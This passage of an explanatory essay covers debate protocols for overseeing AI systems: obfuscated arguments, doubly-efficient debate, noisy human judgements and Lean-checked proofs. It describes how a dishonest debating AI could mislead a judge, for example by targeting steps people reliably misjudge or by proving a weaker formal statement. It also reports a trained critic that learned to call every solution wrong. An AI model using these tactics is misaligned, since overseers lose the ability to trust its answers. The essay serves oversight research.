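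The comments on the 2024 post also suggest that the judge could test whether the winner changes when one side or the other gets more computing power. Many arguments have flaws that are hidden only because nobody has searched for long enough. If an author is asked for the best bridge design, they may offer the best one they found in an hour, and an opponent with ten hours may find a better one.

This test is harder to use against a true argument, because no amount of computing power will find an error that doesn't exist. But it doesn't help with factoring, where an opponent with ten times the computing power will usually still find nothing. The hope is that such wide gaps occur only in problems with extra structure that a debater could exploit, but nobody in the discussion knew how to show this.

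### Writing out every step

Requiring objectors to name a wrong step protects true arguments, but it lets obfuscated ones stand when an honest opponent can't find the error. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) avoids this by requiring the debater who makes an argument to write out all of it in steps that a person could judge.

In the simplest version, the opponent names one step and the earlier results it relies on, and the judge checks only that step. An honest opponent can find an error by working through the same procedure until a result differs from the author's. The error must be in that step because all the earlier results match. An honest debater in either role does only slightly more work than it takes to solve the problem directly, and wins even if the dishonest side has unlimited computing power.

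A dishonest opponent can't win by calling the argument too complex, because the rules don't allow that objection. They lose if they name a correct step. For the 1,000-step argument, one well-chosen check replaces 20 random ones, and both error rates fall to zero. This assumes that people judge each step correctly and that the debaters can predict those judgements. Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that they may be overestimating AI systems' abilities here.

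Sensitive arguments can win under these rules. One of the paper's motivating examples is a legal contract in which a single misplaced comma can cost millions of dollars. Such a contract would do badly under a sensitivity limit, but under these rules the opponent only has to point to the comma.

The judge also has very little to read. *Debate is efficient with your time* calculates this for a computation made up of simple logical operations, each with two inputs. If there are *s* operations, the judge needs to read at most

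log₂ *s* + 3 bits.

The judge reads enough bits to identify the operation the opponent has named, plus three bits for that operation's claimed result and two inputs. The total is about 13 bits for 1,000 operations, 23 for a million and 33 for a billion. No debate can get this total much lower if the answer depends on every part of a long input. The calculation assumes debaters with unlimited computing power, and the paper leaves open whether limited debaters can keep the judge's work this low.

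### The cost of writing it out

The author still has to write everything down, no matter how little the judge reads. In their later paper on prover-estimator debate, Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a large change to a program. The author would have to document how and why every piece of the code works, in enough detail to answer any plausible criticism in advance.

An AI system may also reach its answer in far fewer steps than a person would need to follow the reasoning. Suppose the system takes 10,000 steps, and justifying each of them to a person takes another 10,000. The full argument then has 100 million steps. A recursive debate would need only about 20,000, because the debater making the argument would write out the 10,000 original steps and expand only the disputed one. But the opponent has to know which of the 10,000 steps to dispute, and may again be unable to find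 the error if the argument is obfuscated.

*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* gives a harder case, in which the human version of the reasoning is about as long as all the data used to train the model. The model may have learned a quick and reliable rule from that data, but it could never write out the evidence for the rule, so an honest debater who relied on it would lose.

Even so, this may be close to how people use debate in practice. In a comment on Barnes and Christiano's post, one of the researchers said that having both sides write out their arguments was roughly how they imagined running debate.

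### When people disagree about a step

People don't always give the same verdict on the same step, so Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras also designed a version for noisy judgements. In their example, a researcher wants to know whether caffeine helps college students learn. An AI system reviews the published studies and leaves one out, estimating a 75% chance that a person would find a clear flaw in its methods. If the opponent disputes the estimate, the developers put the question to a group of people. The system that wrote the review wins if the share who see a flaw is close enough to 75%.

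This version brings back a limit on sensitivity, *K*, which measures how much the final result can change when the probabilities of the human verdicts change slightly. If a shift of one percentage point in every verdict's probability can move the result by at most five points, *K* is 5. The number of verdicts needed grows with *K*², so the protocol saves work only when *K* is well below the square root of the number of steps.

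For an argument of 1,000 steps, that square root is about 32. If the conclusion depends on all 1,000 steps being right, *K* is about 1,000, and the protocol requires on the order of a million verdicts. Checking each step directly may well take less work. The constants in the published proof are also large. With them, the protocol requires about 20 million verdicts on the disputed step even when *K* is 1, though a tighter proof could presumably reduce this.

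Consistent human mistakes give a dishonest opponent an advantage. Suppose people reliably misjudge 1% of correct steps. A true argument of 1,000 steps will then contain about ten that a judge would wrongly reject. An opponent who can predict human judgements will point to one of those steps and win. An honest author who anticipates this can try to rewrite the steps, but that works only if there is a version people judge correctly. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open whether debate can work when human verdicts are wrong on some questions.

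The protection may also weaken after training. One proposal is to run the debate without human verdicts once the system is in use, and to trust the author's answer unless the opponent points to a flaw. An opponent that always claimed a flaw would then block every true answer. Training should discourage this, since false objections lose whenever a person checks them. But in the MATH experiment, where the judge was easier to sway, the critic learned to call every solution wrong.

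The single-AI protocols of Chen and colleagues also prevent dishonest objections, because they have no opponent. Apart from the algebraic case, these protocols work if the answer stays the same when a small fraction of the human verdicts behind it are wrong. The number of checks is proportional to 1 divided by that fraction, so an argument that tolerates errors in 5% of its verdicts needs on the order of 20. Chen and colleagues cite a proof by Barbara, Chiesa and Guan that the judge may have to check every verdict if the argument depends on all of them.

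### Proofs that a computer checks

For mathematics, the judge can use the proof checker Lean, as the researchers who designed prover-estimator debate suggested. Lean would check all 1,000 steps of a proof instead of 20. A complaint about the proof's length would then not matter, because Lean either accepts the proof or rejects it.

Formal proof checking has become practical for very long proofs. In September 2026, an internal Anthropic model finished a complete proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean. According to *FLT* (2026), a post on the Xena blog, this was the last theorem left on a 20-year-old list of 100 to formalize. In October, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues wrote in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (2026) that AI had become remarkably good at proving theorems, both formally and informally. But they were deeply concerned by calls to formalize everything as fast as possible, because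 doing it badly could cause lasting damage.

Checking a formal proof can take a lot of computing power. The Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem has 13 million lines. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) reports that the blog's author quickly ran out of memory when trying to check it on an ordinary machine. The check succeeded on a computer with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory, which Anthropic lent the author. A judge also has to trust Lean itself, which has had a bug that could make it accept a false proof.

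### What still needs a human judge

Lean checks that a proof establishes a formal statement, but a person still has to decide whether that statement matches the original question. Xena illustrates this with a two-line attempt to state Fermat's Last Theorem, in which *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* never equals *cⁿ* for natural numbers *a*, *b* and *c* if *n* is at least 3. Lean counts 0 as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. A dishonest debater could use the same kind of mismatch to prove something easier than the claim under debate.

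The mismatch can also be easy to overlook. OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers in October 2026, and 290 of their theorems came with Lean code. In about 38 of these cases, or 13%, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper proves a conjecture in algebra that had been open since 1960, but its Lean code covers only a corollary. OpenAI never claimed that the code covered more, but a judge who knew only that the paper came with checked code could assume that it covered the main result.

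Some statements are long enough that the complexity objection applies again. The company Axiom has produced a checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups, one of the longest results in mathematics. Understanding what it proves depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and the blog's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all the important ones carefully. A dishonest opponent could say that those lines probably contain a mistake, and the judge would have no quick way to refute this.

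The honest side is still better off than before, because definitions are usually much shorter than the proof. The judge can also ask the objector for a specific case where a definition gives the wrong result, like the zeros in the Fermat example. And the proof is evidence that the definitions are right, since a mistake in one of them would often make the theorem false. The blog's author considers this by far the strongest evidence that Axiom's statement is correct.

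Many arguments also contain claims that aren't mathematical. Lean can check that a program does what its specification requires, but not that the specification covers everything an attacker might try. How much Lean helps therefore depends on how many steps it leaves for the judge. If Lean can check 990 of the 1,000 steps in a security argument, a judge with time for 20 checks can examine the other ten. But if 200 steps are about how attackers and users behave, Lean can't check them, and if one is wrong, the judge has only a 10% chance of finding it. A dishonest opponent can then accept all the mathematics and claim that one of those 200 steps is probably wrong.
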